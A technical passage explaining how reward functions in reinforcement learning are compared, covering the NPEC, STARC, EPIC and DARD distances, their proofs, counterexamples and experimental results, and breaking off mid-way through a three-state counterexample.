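The rule for a zero denominator creates a false positive even in finite environments. If R_B is the zero reward, a constant or any other pure shaping term, every reward has a distance of 0 to it. In the other direction, NPEC(0, R) = U(0, R)/U(0, R) = 1 for any R that is not pure shaping. Gleave and colleagues justify the rule by noting that all policies are optimal for a reward equivalent to zero. A distance of 0 is therefore correct if equivalence means sharing at least one optimal policy, but under the three stricter notions it is wrong for any R under which some policies are better than others.

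If a reward model has learned nothing and gives the same output everywhere, NPEC gives it a perfect score when it is R_B and the worst possible score when it is R_A, so the reference should be R_B. The special rule for a zero denominator doesn't cover a learned reward that is constant apart from slight noise. If that reward is R_B, the denominator is tiny and NPEC measures how well the reference matches the noise.

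Order can also matter when neither reward is trivial by this definition. Gleave and colleagues give a counterexample with two states, one action, γ = 1 and p = 1. The coverage distribution contains only each state's transition to itself, with equal weight. Shaping adds Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 to these transitions, so only the scale can vary. R_A gives 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and R_B gives 1 in both. Each reward has an average absolute value of 1, so both denominators are 1.

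- From R_A to R_B, the distance is ½(|0 − 1| + |2λ − 1|). It is smallest at λ = ½, where it equals ½.
- From R_B to R_A, the distance is ½(|λ − 0| + |λ − 2|). This is 1 for every λ up to 2 and larger after that.

NPEC is ½ in one direction because the search can match the second state without worsening the fit in the first. It is 1 in the other direction because improving the fit in either state worsens it in the other by the same amount.

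The counterexample needs γ = 1, because shaping could cancel both rewards completely if γ were below 1. But the asymmetry can still occur with discounting. Suppose four actions lead straight to the end state and give 0, 2, 0 and −2 under R_A, and 1, 1, −1 and −1 under R_B. Shaping can add a constant, but by symmetry the best constant is 0. The same calculation gives ½ and 1 for any γ.

For p = 2, the angle is the same in both directions, so NPEC is symmetric between rewards that are not pure shaping. It is 0.71 for both of these examples. It also obeys the triangle inequality between such rewards, because angles do and NPEC is the sine of the angle up to 90° and 1 beyond that. This function preserves the inequality because it starts at 0 and never gets steeper.

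### Running the search

With a small table of states, the search has an exact solution. For p = 2 it is a least-squares problem with one unknown for each state's potential and one for the scale, which must not be negative. In larger or continuous environments, Gleave and colleagues use gradient descent on

exp(ν)R_A(s, a, s') + c + γΦ_w(s') − Φ_w(s),

where Φ_w is a neural network with weights w. Writing the scale as exp(ν) keeps it positive. The constant c is redundant if the network can add one itself, but it makes the search easier. The procedure is as follows:

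1. Fit λR_A + c to R_B by least squares on 16,386 transitions, with no potential and with λ ≥ 0.
2. Start the search from ν = log λ and this value of c.
3. Draw transitions in batches of 4,096, up to a million in total, and adjust ν, c and w after each batch to reduce the squared difference from R_B.
4. Do the same with the zero reward in place of R_A, and divide the first distance by the second.

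The first step is included because gradient descent converged reliably only when ν and c started close to their best values. This is unsurprising given the settings. A million transitions allow about 244 updates, and the optimiser, Adam, typically changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate in each update. At a learning rate of 0.01, ν can move by about 2.4 in total, which changes the scale by a factor of about 11.

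The least-squares fit can start the search in the wrong place because it ignores shaping. R and its shaped version are equivalent, but their correlation is −0.86, so the fit's best non-negative λ is 0. A program has to replace this with a small positive scale, since the logarithm of 0 is not finite. If that scale is one millionth, ν needs almost 1,400 updates of 0.01 to bring it back to 1.

Any version of R_A that the search finds is at least as far from R_B as the nearest one, so the result is an upper bound on U, apart from sampling error. NPEC divides one upper bound by another, so the quotient may be too high or too low. For example, let u be a reward of length 1 with no shaping part, and let S be a shaping term of length 20, both averaging zero. Suppose the network learns none of the potential behind S, while the scale and constant reach their best values.

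| R_A | R_B | True NPEC | Numerator found | Denominator found | Reported NPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + S | u | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| u + S | −u + S | 1 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 0.10 |

The first pair is equivalent, but the search gives a false negative because it cannot remove S from R_A and shrinks the whole reward instead. The second pair is opposed, but the two rewards look close because S cancels in the numerator and stays in the denominator. This kind of false positive could arise if two rewards contain the same large progress bonus.

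A reported value above 1 must be wrong, and Gleave and colleagues often obtained such values for two simulated running robots. A value that is too low can't be detected this way. Because both searches can only overestimate the distance, a tester can run each one several times from different starting points, then divide the smallest numerator found by the smallest denominator.

### Deterministic and random transitions

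The exact NPEC distance between two nontrivial rewards is 0 if and only if they order policies identically, provided that transitions are deterministic, there are finitely many states, every state is reachable, and the coverage distribution gives positive probability to exactly the possible transitions.

Giving weight to impossible transitions makes the test stricter. On a dry floor, NPEC stays at 0 when the reward for leaving the hall drops from 10 to 9.9. It rises to 0.003 if the tester adds a transition from going left directly to the end state, with the same weight as the other four. This is a false negative on a dry floor, where the two rewards order policies the same way. On the slippery floor described earlier, they order policies in opposite ways, so 0.003 is too low to reflect the relative regret.

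When transitions are random, redistribution changes the rewards for outcomes that do occur, and the search cannot undo it. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble that leads to g with probability 0.8 and otherwise to b, with half of the covered transitions on each action. The two rewards have a correlation of −0.96, although every policy has the same expected return under both. Shaping can only add a constant here, so the angle between the rewards is obtuse and NPEC is 1, the same score as for a reward and its negative. The STARC distances, by Skalse and colleagues, avoid this false negative by removing redistribution as well as shaping.

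Random transitions can also produce false positives. Suppose both reward functions give 11 for g and −40 for b, so that the gamble is worth 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 40 = 0.8 on average. The first function gives 0.9 for the safe action and the second gives 0.75. The safe action is therefore better under the first function and the gamble is better under the second, so the two functions rank any two policies with different expected returns in opposite order. But NPEC is only about 0.005, because the large rewards for g and b, which mostly cancel in the average, account for most of the length of both reward vectors.

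## Using the transition probabilities: STARC

NPEC ignores differences that come from scaling or potential shaping, but not those that come from next-state redistribution. The same is true of EPIC, which takes the Pearson distance between two rewards after removing shaping. When transitions are random, both can therefore assign a large distance to two rewards that order policies identically. DARD, a variant of EPIC that uses the transition probabilities, can do the same because it still removes only shaping. Skalse and colleagues designed the STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances to ignore differences from redistribution as well. These distances depend on the transition probabilities τ because the probability of each next state determines whether a change counts as redistribution.

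### The three steps

STARC is a family of distances, all of which follow the same steps:

1. Replace each reward R with a canonical form c(R). The function c must be linear, and c(R) may differ from R only by shaping and redistribution. Two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in those ways.
2. Divide c(R) by its norm, which removes the scale. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
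3. Measure the distance between the two results with a norm, or with a metric that stays within constant factors of one.

The policy-ordering theorem implies that the first two steps remove exactly the differences that don't affect the ordering of policies. The distance between two reward functions is therefore zero exactly when they give the same ordering.

The tester can choose the norms. The options include the usual ones and the range of available returns, max J − min J, which Skalse and colleagues prove is a norm on canonical forms. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use the Euclidean norm in step 2 and half the Euclidean distance in step 3, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

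A trivial reward, which gives every policy the same expected return, has zero as its canonical form. Trivial rewards therefore have distance 0 from each other and ½ from every nontrivial reward. NPEC, by contrast, gives every reward a distance of 0 from a constant reference.

### Value-adjusted levelling

Skalse and colleagues give a simple canonical form called value-adjusted levelling. For any fixed policy π, it is

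c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

where the expectation is over next states S' drawn from τ(· | s, a), and V^π is the value function of π under R. The two terms in V^π are potential shaping with V^π as the potential. Taking the expectation is a redistribution, because it gives every outcome of an action the same average reward.

The expected value of R(s, a, S') + γV^π(S') is Q^π(s, a), so the whole expression equals Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which is the advantage function A^π(s, a).

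The advantage function meets the conditions in step 1. It is linear in R because Q^π and V^π are, and neither shaping nor redistribution changes it. If two rewards have the same advantage function, shaping and redistribution can turn the first reward into that function, and that function into the second reward.

In the small environment, the left route has a return of 9 and the right route has a return of 2. If π chooses between them with equal probability, the value of the start state is 5.5, so going left has an advantage of 3.5 and going right has an advantage of −3.5. All other advantages are zero. Under the first shaped version of this reward, the returns are −11 and −18 and the value of the start state is −14.5, so the advantages are the same.

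The tester can use any policy, as long as it is the same for both rewards. For R, a policy that always goes left gives advantages of 0 and −7, which are not a positive multiple of 3.5 and −3.5. A tester who used a different policy for each reward could therefore conclude that R is not equivalent to itself.

Skalse and colleagues remark that V^π could even be computed in a different environment, chosen to make the computation easy. This works for shaping, but it doesn't work for redistribution if the other environment has different transition probabilities. For example, the earlier gamble leads to g with probability 0.8 and to b otherwise. The first reward function gives 1 for g and 0 for b, the second gives 0.5 for g and 2 for b, and both give 0.9 for a safe action. If V^π is computed in an environment where g and b are equally likely, the formula gives 0.1 for the gamble and 0.2 for the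 safe action under the first reward function, but −0.275 and −0.175 under the second. The two reward functions are equivalent, but their supposed canonical forms are not positive multiples of each other.

### Comparing advantage functions

Value-adjusted levelling leads to an exact test. Two rewards give the same policy ordering if and only if

A₂^π(s, a) = λA₁^π(s, a) for some λ > 0 and every s and a,

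or both advantage functions are zero everywhere.

To see why proportional advantages are enough, shape R with V^π as the potential. This lowers every policy's expected return by the average of V^π over the initial states, which is J(π). The expected reward for each state and action is then A^π(s, a), so for any other policy π',

J(π') − J(π) = Σ d_π'(s, a) A^π(s, a),

where d_π' is the occupancy measure of π'. If A₂^π is λ times A₁^π, then the difference between any policy and π is λ times as large under R₂ as under R₁, so the orderings match. The other direction follows from the policy-ordering theorem. If the orderings match, R₂ is λR₁ plus shaping and redistribution, which do not affect the advantages.

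In the slip example, the safe action gives 0.5. The risky action gives 1 if the agent doesn't slip, and if it does, 0 under R₁ and −4 under R₂. Let π choose each action half the time. At a slip probability of p = 0, the advantages are +0.25 for risky and −0.25 for safe under both rewards, so the orderings match. At p = 0.2, they are +0.15 and −0.15 under R₁ but −0.25 and +0.25 under R₂, so the orderings are opposite. The table gives the risky action's advantage for more values of p, and the safe action's advantage is always the negative of it.

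| Slip probability p | Risky action, R₁ | Risky action, R₂ | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.05 | −1.25 | 0 |

With a single choice between two actions, the distance can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. At p = 0.1, R₂ is trivial, so an error of 0.001 in the estimated value of the risky action would move the distance from 0.5 to 0 or 1. The test therefore needs accurate value estimates when one of the rewards is nearly trivial.

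Adding the hasty action from the earlier example makes intermediate distances possible. With p = 0.05 and a policy that chooses each action with probability 1/3, the advantages of the risky, hasty and safe actions are 0.18, 0.08 and −0.27 under R₁ and 0.25, −0.25 and 0 under R₂. The two sets of advantages are far from proportional, and the distance is 0.63, although the rollout loss is zero.

The test also corrects both of NPEC's errors under random transitions. The two rewards for the gamble have an NPEC distance of 1, but under both rewards the gamble's advantage is −0.05 and the safe action's is +0.05, so the STARC distance is 0. The NPEC distance is only about 0.005 for the pair that gives 11 for g and −40 for b, but the gamble's advantage is −0.05 under the first reward and +0.025 under the second, so the STARC distance is 1.

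### Solving for a scale and a potential

A tester can also check the policy-ordering theorem directly, without choosing a policy. Let r₁(s, a) and r₂(s, a) be the expected rewards for taking a in s. The two rewards order policies identically if and only if there are a λ > 0 and a potential Φ such that

r₂(s, a) = λr₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s)

for every state and action. Redistribution does not appear, because averaging over next states has already removed it. This is a linear feasibility problem with |S||A| equations and |S| + 1 unknowns. If R₁ is not trivial, the equations have at most one solution for λ, so the tester can solve them without the condition on its sign and then check that it is positive.

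At p = 0.2 in the slip example, the equation for the end state forces its potential to be zero. The other two equations are 0 = 0.8λ − Φ(start) for the risky action and 0.5 = 0.5λ − Φ(start) for the safe one. Subtracting gives 0.3λ = −0.5, so λ is about −1.67 and the test fails. At p = 0, the solution is λ = 1 and Φ = 0.

Solving the equations by elimination takes on the order of |S|³|A| operations, or about 10 billion for 1,000 states and 10 actions. The advantage test takes about |S|³ operations to find the value functions and |S|²|A| to compute and compare the advantages, or only about a billion in total for the same problem.

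To check whether two rewards differ only by scaling and shaping, and so order policies identically in every environment with this discount factor, the tester leaves the rewards unaveraged:

R₂(s, a, s') = λR₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every s, a and s'. There are now |S|²|A| equations, but they are easier to solve. Pick any action a₀. The equation for a transition from s back to itself gives

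Φ(s) = [λR₁(s, a₀, s) − R₂(s, a₀, s)]/(1 − γ).

Substituting this into the other equations leaves λ as the only unknown, so the amount of computation is proportional to the size of the reward table, which has 10 million entries here. The computation doesn't require transition probabilities.

A pass guarantees the same ordering under all transition probabilities, but two reward functions can fail and still have the same ordering under all of them. In the earlier example from Skalse and Abate, where one action either stays in s₁ or moves on, the equations have no solution even though the orderings always agree. If only a few environments matter, the tester can avoid this false negative by solving the averaged equations separately for each environment, with its own λ and Φ.

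All these tests assume that the two rewards share the same states and actions. Even-Dar and Mansour's *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* gives a polynomial-time test for whether two whole decision processes are equivalent, even if they have different numbers of states. The test first reduces each process to its smallest equivalent, using a procedure by Givan and colleagues. The procedure groups states that have the same reward for every action, then splits any group whose members differ in their probability of moving to some group, until no group needs splitting. If the two reduced processes have different sizes, they are not equivalent. Otherwise the test puts them side by side as one process and reduces that. They are equivalent if and only if the result is no larger than either one alone, because then every state in one has a match in the other.

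Matched states must have identical rewards, so this test treats R and 100R as different, and usually a reward and its shaped version too. One fix is to replace each reward, before running the test, with its advantage function under the uniform policy, scaled so that the largest absolute value is 1.

### The minimal canonical form

Value-adjusted levelling gives a different canonical form for each policy. Shaping and redistribution can turn R into many rewards, and the one with the smallest norm is another possible canonical form. Skalse and colleagues call this form minimal and prove that it exists and is unique for any weighted Euclidean norm. NPEC's search has the same geometry but removes only shaping.

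The minimal form is the part of R that is orthogonal to every reward that shaping and redistribution can produce from the zero reward. Transitions in the small environment are deterministic, so redistribution affects only impossible transitions. The minimal form is therefore the remainder from the NPEC calculation, and its root-mean-square length over the four possible transitions is 1.84. The advantage function under the uniform policy has a length of 2.47.

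To find the minimal form, give each transition the weight w(s, a)τ(s' | s, a), where w is how much the tester wants each state and action to count. The weighted mean square of R is then

Σ w(s, a)[r(s, a)² + Var(R | s, a)],

where the variance is over the possible next states. Redistribution can reduce the variance to zero without changing r, so the best choice is to give every outcome the average reward. That leaves a least-squares problem with one unknown per state, which is to choose Φ to minimise

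Σ w(s, a)[r(s, a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s)]².

Skalse and colleagues left minimal forms out of their experiments because they thought computing them would take too much computation. That seems too pessimistic for Euclidean norms. Their random environments had 32 states and 4 actions, so finding the minimal form is a least-squares problem with 128 squared terms and 32 unknowns. An unweighted norm changes only the weights, dividing each term by the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. Other norms may have no minimal form that is linear in R.

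After normalisation, half the distance between two nontrivial minimal forms is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them. Skalse and Abate use this version of the distance in their work on inverse reinforcement learning. Even if NPEC's search also removed redistribution, it would still not distinguish unrelated rewards from opposed ones.

### Why a small distance means a small loss

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d is sound. In a given environment, there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

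J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the regret under R₁. The proof has three parts:

1. If the two normalised rewards differ by at most δ on every transition, then no policy's expected return differs by more than δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).
2. If π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under the second normalised reward, it is worse by at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the first, since each of the two returns changes by at most δ/(1 − γ).
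3. Undoing the normalisation multiplies the loss by the norm of c(R₁). This norm is at most a constant times the range of returns, because the range is itself a norm on canonical forms, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other.

### Why a large distance means a possible loss

STARC distances are also complete. There is a constant L > 0 such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) loses at least

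J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The proof represents each policy as a point, its occupancy measure. The set of these points has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and J is linear on it. Projecting a reward onto those dimensions gives the direction in which that reward's J rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the directions for R₁ and R₂.

The set contains a small ball. If θ is at most 90°, some diameter of the ball lies in the plane of the two directions and is perpendicular to the one for R₂. The policies at its ends have the same return under R₂, but their returns under R₁ differ by an amount proportional to sin θ. Switching from one to the other can therefore lose this amount under R₁ without lowering the return under R₂. The rest of the proof shows that θ is at least a constant times d.

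Skalse and colleagues use this pair of policies for every angle, which leaves a gap in their proof for angles above 90°. If the rewards are opposed, for example, policies that have equal returns under R₂ also have equal returns under R₁, so switching between them loses nothing. The theorem still holds for these angles, because a switch directly against the direction for R₁ causes the largest loss possible within the ball and does not reduce the return under R₂.

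The three-action example contains such a pair of policies. The left, middle and right actions give 9, 6 and 2 under R_A, and 9, 3 and 2 under R_B. Each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three actions. One policy always takes the middle action. Another takes the left action with probability 1/7 and the right one with probability 6/7. Both return 3 under R_B, but they return 6 and 3 under R_A. Switching from the first to the second therefore loses 3 out of a range of 7, or 43%, and no other permitted switch loses more. The angle between the projected rewards is 27°, and the STARC distance with a uniform policy is 0.23.

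Nobody would choose either of these policies. An agent trained on either reward takes the left action and loses nothing, so if only the optimal policies matter, a distance of 0.23 is a false negative. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

If two pseudometrics d₁ and d₂ are each sound and complete, they are within constant factors of each other. The worst relative regret is at least L₁d₁ and at most U₂d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping d₁ and d₂ gives a bound in the other direction. All STARC distances are therefore within constant factors of one another and of the angle θ. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no other distance should improve on them substantially.

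### How loose the constants can be

Two distances can be within constant factors of each other and still differ a lot in practice, or give different answers about which of two rewards is closer to a third. In the three-action example, the distance between R_A and R_B is 0.15 if the fixed policy for value-adjusted levelling always takes the left action, 0.19 if it always takes the right one and 0.37 if it always takes the middle one. With a cut-off of 0.2, R_B would count as a substitute for R_A in the first two cases but not in the third.

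The upper bound can be far above the actual loss. If the tester normalises by the range of returns and uses the largest difference on any transition as the distance, U is 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. Relative regret never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.05 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

The lower bound can also be very weak. Suppose the agent makes one choice at the start and then, with probability 0.001, reaches a second state where it makes another. Choosing correctly is worth 1 in either state. R₁ and R₂ agree about the first choice but disagree about the second. With a uniform policy, all the advantages are ±0.5, so the canonical forms are at right angles and the distance is 0.71. But with γ = 0.9, the second choice contributes at most 0.0009 to the expected return, so the worst relative regret is about 0.002. Weighting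 each state by how often the agent visits it reduces the distance to 0.03.

When the environment is small enough to write down as a table, the tester can instead calculate the worst relative regret exactly. It is the largest value of J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) subject to J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), divided by the range of J₁. Expected returns are linear in the occupancy measures, and occupancy measures are the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations, so the maximization is a linear program with 2|S||A| unknowns. The 43% in the three-action example comes from solving such a program.

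The proofs also require finitely many states and actions. In infinite-dimensional spaces, norms need not be within constant factors of each other, so the third part of the soundness proof fails. A tester can still estimate a STARC distance in a continuous environment by sampling, but without the guarantees.

### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

A STARC distance applies to one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. In the slip example, it jumps from 0 to 1 as p rises from 0.05 to 0.2. Changing the discount factor can have the same effect. The distance between the original reward and the earlier shaped reward with a potential of −100 in the hall is 0 at γ = 0.9 but 1 at γ = 0.8, where the two rewards favour different routes. For a reward meant for a different environment, Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transition probabilities of the environment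 where the agent will run.

Skalse and Abate use the minimal version of the distance to study how sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to wrong assumptions. The learning algorithm has to assume how the observed agent chooses its actions, for example that it maximises return plus an entropy bonus. The assumption is ε-robust to a particular error if, despite that error, every reward the algorithm could infer is within ε of the true one.

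A wrong weight on the entropy bonus changes only the scale of the inferred reward, so the distance to the true reward stays at zero. But if the agent's actions affect the transitions, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, rules out any guarantee for ε below 0.5.

For example, suppose the agent in the small environment has γ = 0.9 and goes left, but the algorithm assumes γ = 0.89. The observed behaviour then fits both the original reward and a version shaped with γ = 0.89 and a potential of 1,000 in the hall. The shaped version gives 890 for entering the hall and −990 for leaving it. At γ = 0.89, the left route returns 8.9 under both rewards, but at the agent's γ of 0.9, it returns 890 − 891 = −1 under the shaped reward. That is less than the right route's 2, so the shaped reward is at distance 1 from the true one, yet the algorithm can't rule it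 out from the behaviour.

The potential has to be large to reverse the preference. With an error of 0.01 in the discount factor, it must exceed 700, although no reward in the original exceeds 10. An algorithm that favours small rewards would not choose a reward function shaped with such a large potential. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of these negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward. Under their formula, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5, which they call nearly orthogonal, corresponds to an angle of 60° and a correlation of 0.5.

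Small errors in the observed policy are even more damaging. If the agent's policy varies continuously with the reward, no guarantee is possible for any ε below 1, because two nearly trivial rewards can be opposed and still produce almost the same behaviour. With an entropy weight of 7 in the small environment, an agent goes left 50.02% of the time under 0.001R and 49.98% under −0.001R, although the distance between these rewards is 1. An observer would need to see about 16 million choices for the difference from 50% to equal two standard errors.

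If the algorithm assumes that the agent is optimal, it can't guarantee an arbitrarily small distance even when the assumption is true, except in environments with one state and two actions. For instance, the left action is optimal under both R_A and R_B from the three-action example, so seeing an agent take it doesn't distinguish them. In a longer article, Skalse and Abate put these results into a framework that also covers the ambiguity left when all the assumptions are right.

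### Distances proposed since STARC

Yu and colleagues describe STARC as more general than two other distances, EPIC and DARD. A later paper, *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, proposes a distance for data sets that contain only a few of the possible transitions. The paper gives an upper bound on regret that shrinks to zero as the distance does, but the bound covers only the policies that are optimal for each reward, whereas soundness covers every pair of policies.

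*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) instead makes the measure depend on how the reward will be used. If people will use it to score unseen trajectories, the measure is the largest error in the return of any trajectory. If they will use it to plan in a known environment, the measure reflects the quality of the resulting plan. Some of these measures are not metrics. Whether two rewards count as equivalent can depend on the use. For example, R and 100R have a STARC distance of 0, but they give the left route in the small environment returns of 9 and 900, so neither can replace the other for scoring trajectories.

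## When rewards can only be sampled

The exact tests need a list of every state and action. In Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, a state is 11 real numbers and an action is two, so no such list exists. The tester instead draws transitions from a coverage distribution and estimates the distance from that sample.

A sample can easily miss a small region. Gleave and colleagues used a sample of 32,768 transitions for EPIC. If one transition in 100,000 falls in the region, a sample of that size misses it 72% of the time. This matters if the region's reward is high, because an agent trained on that reward may spend all its time there.

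### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. In their maze task, Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, far from the agent and on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than the true reward at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

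The researchers estimated Mirage's distance from the true reward using transitions from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step.

| Source of transitions | EPIC distance | 95% interval | EPIC distance from the true reward to itself | ERC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.0035 to 0.035 | 0.00006 | 0.035 |
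| Expert | 0.00005 | 0.00002 to 0.00009 | 0.00005 | below 0.00001 |
| Mixture | 0.397 | 0.381 to 0.414 | 0.00004 | 0.166 |

The expert goes straight to the goal and almost never comes near the false one. On the expert's transitions, Mirage is as close to the true reward as the true reward is to itself, so no cut-off could separate them. The random policy rarely gets that far. The mixture's expert actions often take it around the wall, and its random actions then make it stray from the goal.

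The random policy's result of 0.017 is a false positive at most plausible cut-offs. It is even lower than the distances of two learned rewards that trained nearly expert policies. But its interval is a reason for caution, because the upper end is ten times the lower end, while the intervals for the learned rewards stayed within 1% of the mean. A wide interval from a large sample suggests that a few rare transitions account for most of the difference, and a tester can inspect those individually.

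The rollout method detects Mirage if the trained policy finds the false goal. Adding that policy's transitions to the sample would let a distance detect it too, but this requires a training run.

### Choosing the coverage distribution

The regret bound that Gleave and colleagues prove for EPIC shows how coverage affects the guarantee. With finitely many states and actions, a policy optimal for R_B loses at most

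16K‖R_A‖₂/(1 − γ) × EPIC distance

under R_A. K must be large enough that K times a transition's coverage probability is at least the probability that either reward's optimal policy makes that transition at any given time step. Suppose the policy that is optimal for Mirage eventually always stays at the false goal, and that transition has a coverage probability of one in 100,000. K is then at least 100,000, and with γ = 0.99 the factor in front of ‖R_A‖₂ is at least 160 million. If the coverage probability is zero, there is no bound at all.

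With uniform coverage of every combination of state, action and next state, K is at most |S|²|A|. In a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, each with one outcome, that limit is 40,000. Only 400 of those combinations can occur, and covering just those uniformly lowers the limit to 400. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

The researchers also tested four deliberately bad distributions. One reward, learned by regression on the true reward, had an EPIC distance of 0.036 under the random policy. This rose to 0.40 when they drew the numbers describing each state independently, which produces impossible transitions, and to 0.71 when they confined the random policy to a small square that excluded the goal. The paper states that EPIC's ranking of the four learned rewards changed under only one of the bad distributions, but its table shows changes under two: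 the small square and a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

EPIC's definition allows one distribution for removing shaping and another for computing the correlation. Skalse and colleagues note that some of the theoretical results no longer hold when the two distributions differ.

### Rewards for impossible transitions

To remove shaping, EPIC replaces each reward with the canonical form

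C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where A is a random action, and S and S' are random states from the same distribution. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R(s, a, s'). The term with R(s', A, S') cancels the γΦ(s'), the one with R(s, A, S') cancels the −Φ(s), and the averages of Φ that remain cancel one another. S and S' don't depend on the transition being compared. S and S' are drawn independently, so most of the transitions in these averages are impossible (at least 99% in the 10-by-10 grid).

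Evaluating a reward on impossible transitions is harmless if the reward is a formula that makes sense for any pair of states. But a neural network trained on real transitions gives arbitrary values for impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

Suppose these arbitrary values shift the average E[R(s, A, S')] by e(s). The canonical form then shifts by γe(s') − e(s), plus a constant. This shift is potential shaping, so EPIC leaves shaping in the learned reward that it removes from the true one, and the two look different even if they are equivalent on every transition that can occur. The difference is real if the environment might change to allow transitions that are now impossible, and a false negative otherwise.

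### DARD

The same paper proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the transition probabilities to choose next states. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S″) − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S″)],

where S' is a next state drawn from τ(· | s, A), and S″ is one drawn from τ(· | s', A). DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

Potential shaping adds four pieces to this expression:

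- γΦ(s') − Φ(s) from the reward itself
- γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γΦ(s') from the second term
- −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s) from the third
- −γ²E[Φ(S″)] + γE[Φ(S')] from the last

They add up to zero, so shaping has no effect. However, the last term of the canonical form pairs S' with S″, a successor of s' that may not be reachable from S'. The cancellation depends on this mismatch, since a true successor of S' would generally have a different average potential. The paper argues that these transitions are at least close to possible ones.

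Its experiments used Reacher and Bouncing Balls, a task in which the agent moves to a goal while avoiding other balls. For each reward, the table gives its distance from the true reward, computed on transitions from a random policy, and the true return of policies trained on it. Policies trained on the true reward returned 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
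|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped true reward, with random noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned by regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Learned by regression, with random next states in training | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the cause of EPIC's errors. Both rows use the same learning method, but in the third the network was also trained on the kind of transitions that EPIC queries, and EPIC's distance in Bouncing Balls fell from 0.690 to 0.014. The effect is this large partly because the researchers deliberately gave the network input features that they expected to fail on impossible transitions. They didn't do this in Reacher, where the same change lowered the distance from 0.182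 to 0.027.

In Reacher, EPIC rated the preference reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, although policies trained on the preference reward did much worse. The two EPIC distances differed by 0.017, only about 1.5 standard errors. DARD ranked the rewards correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the regression reward and 0.064 for the preference reward. That difference of 0.014 is nearly five standard errors, but it is small given that the regression reward trains good policies and those trained on the preference reward lose 60% of the return.

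DARD can also use a learned transition model, which usually gave nearly the same distances. With expert transitions in Reacher, though, the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The model overestimated small movements, so it often placed the arm clearly outside the goal area, where rewards were easier to predict. Such errors can produce false positives. If a driving model never predicts a collision, two rewards that differ only on collisions may appear equivalent under DARD, unless the sample contains collisions.

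DARD failed on the maze task that Gleave and colleagues had used. A reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 0.195 with random transitions and 0.480 with expert ones, while EPIC gave 0.015 and 0.034. In that maze, one step barely changes the reward, so subtracting the rewards of nearby transitions removes most of the signal and leaves the learned reward's errors. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 across the maze but 0.01 among neighbouring transitions, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 in both cases. The Pearson distance is then about 0.005 across the maze and 0.38 among neighbours. Making each time step five times longer reduced DARD's distances to 0.016 and 0.048.

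### A three-state counterexample

Skalse and colleagues object that DARD came without a regret bound and lacks STARC's guarantees. Another problem is that the last term of DARD's formula depends on s and s' jointly. In general, no potential can produce such a term, so the canonical form need not be a shaped version of the original reward.

An environment with three states shows how much this can matter. From X, the agent chooses between Y and Z. From Y it always returns to X, and once in Z it stays there. When s = X, the last term includes a transition from Z to X if s' = Y and one from Y to Z if s' = Z, neither of which can occur. Suppose three reward functions give 0 to every transition not listed here, γ is 0.9, and DARD weights both actions equally.

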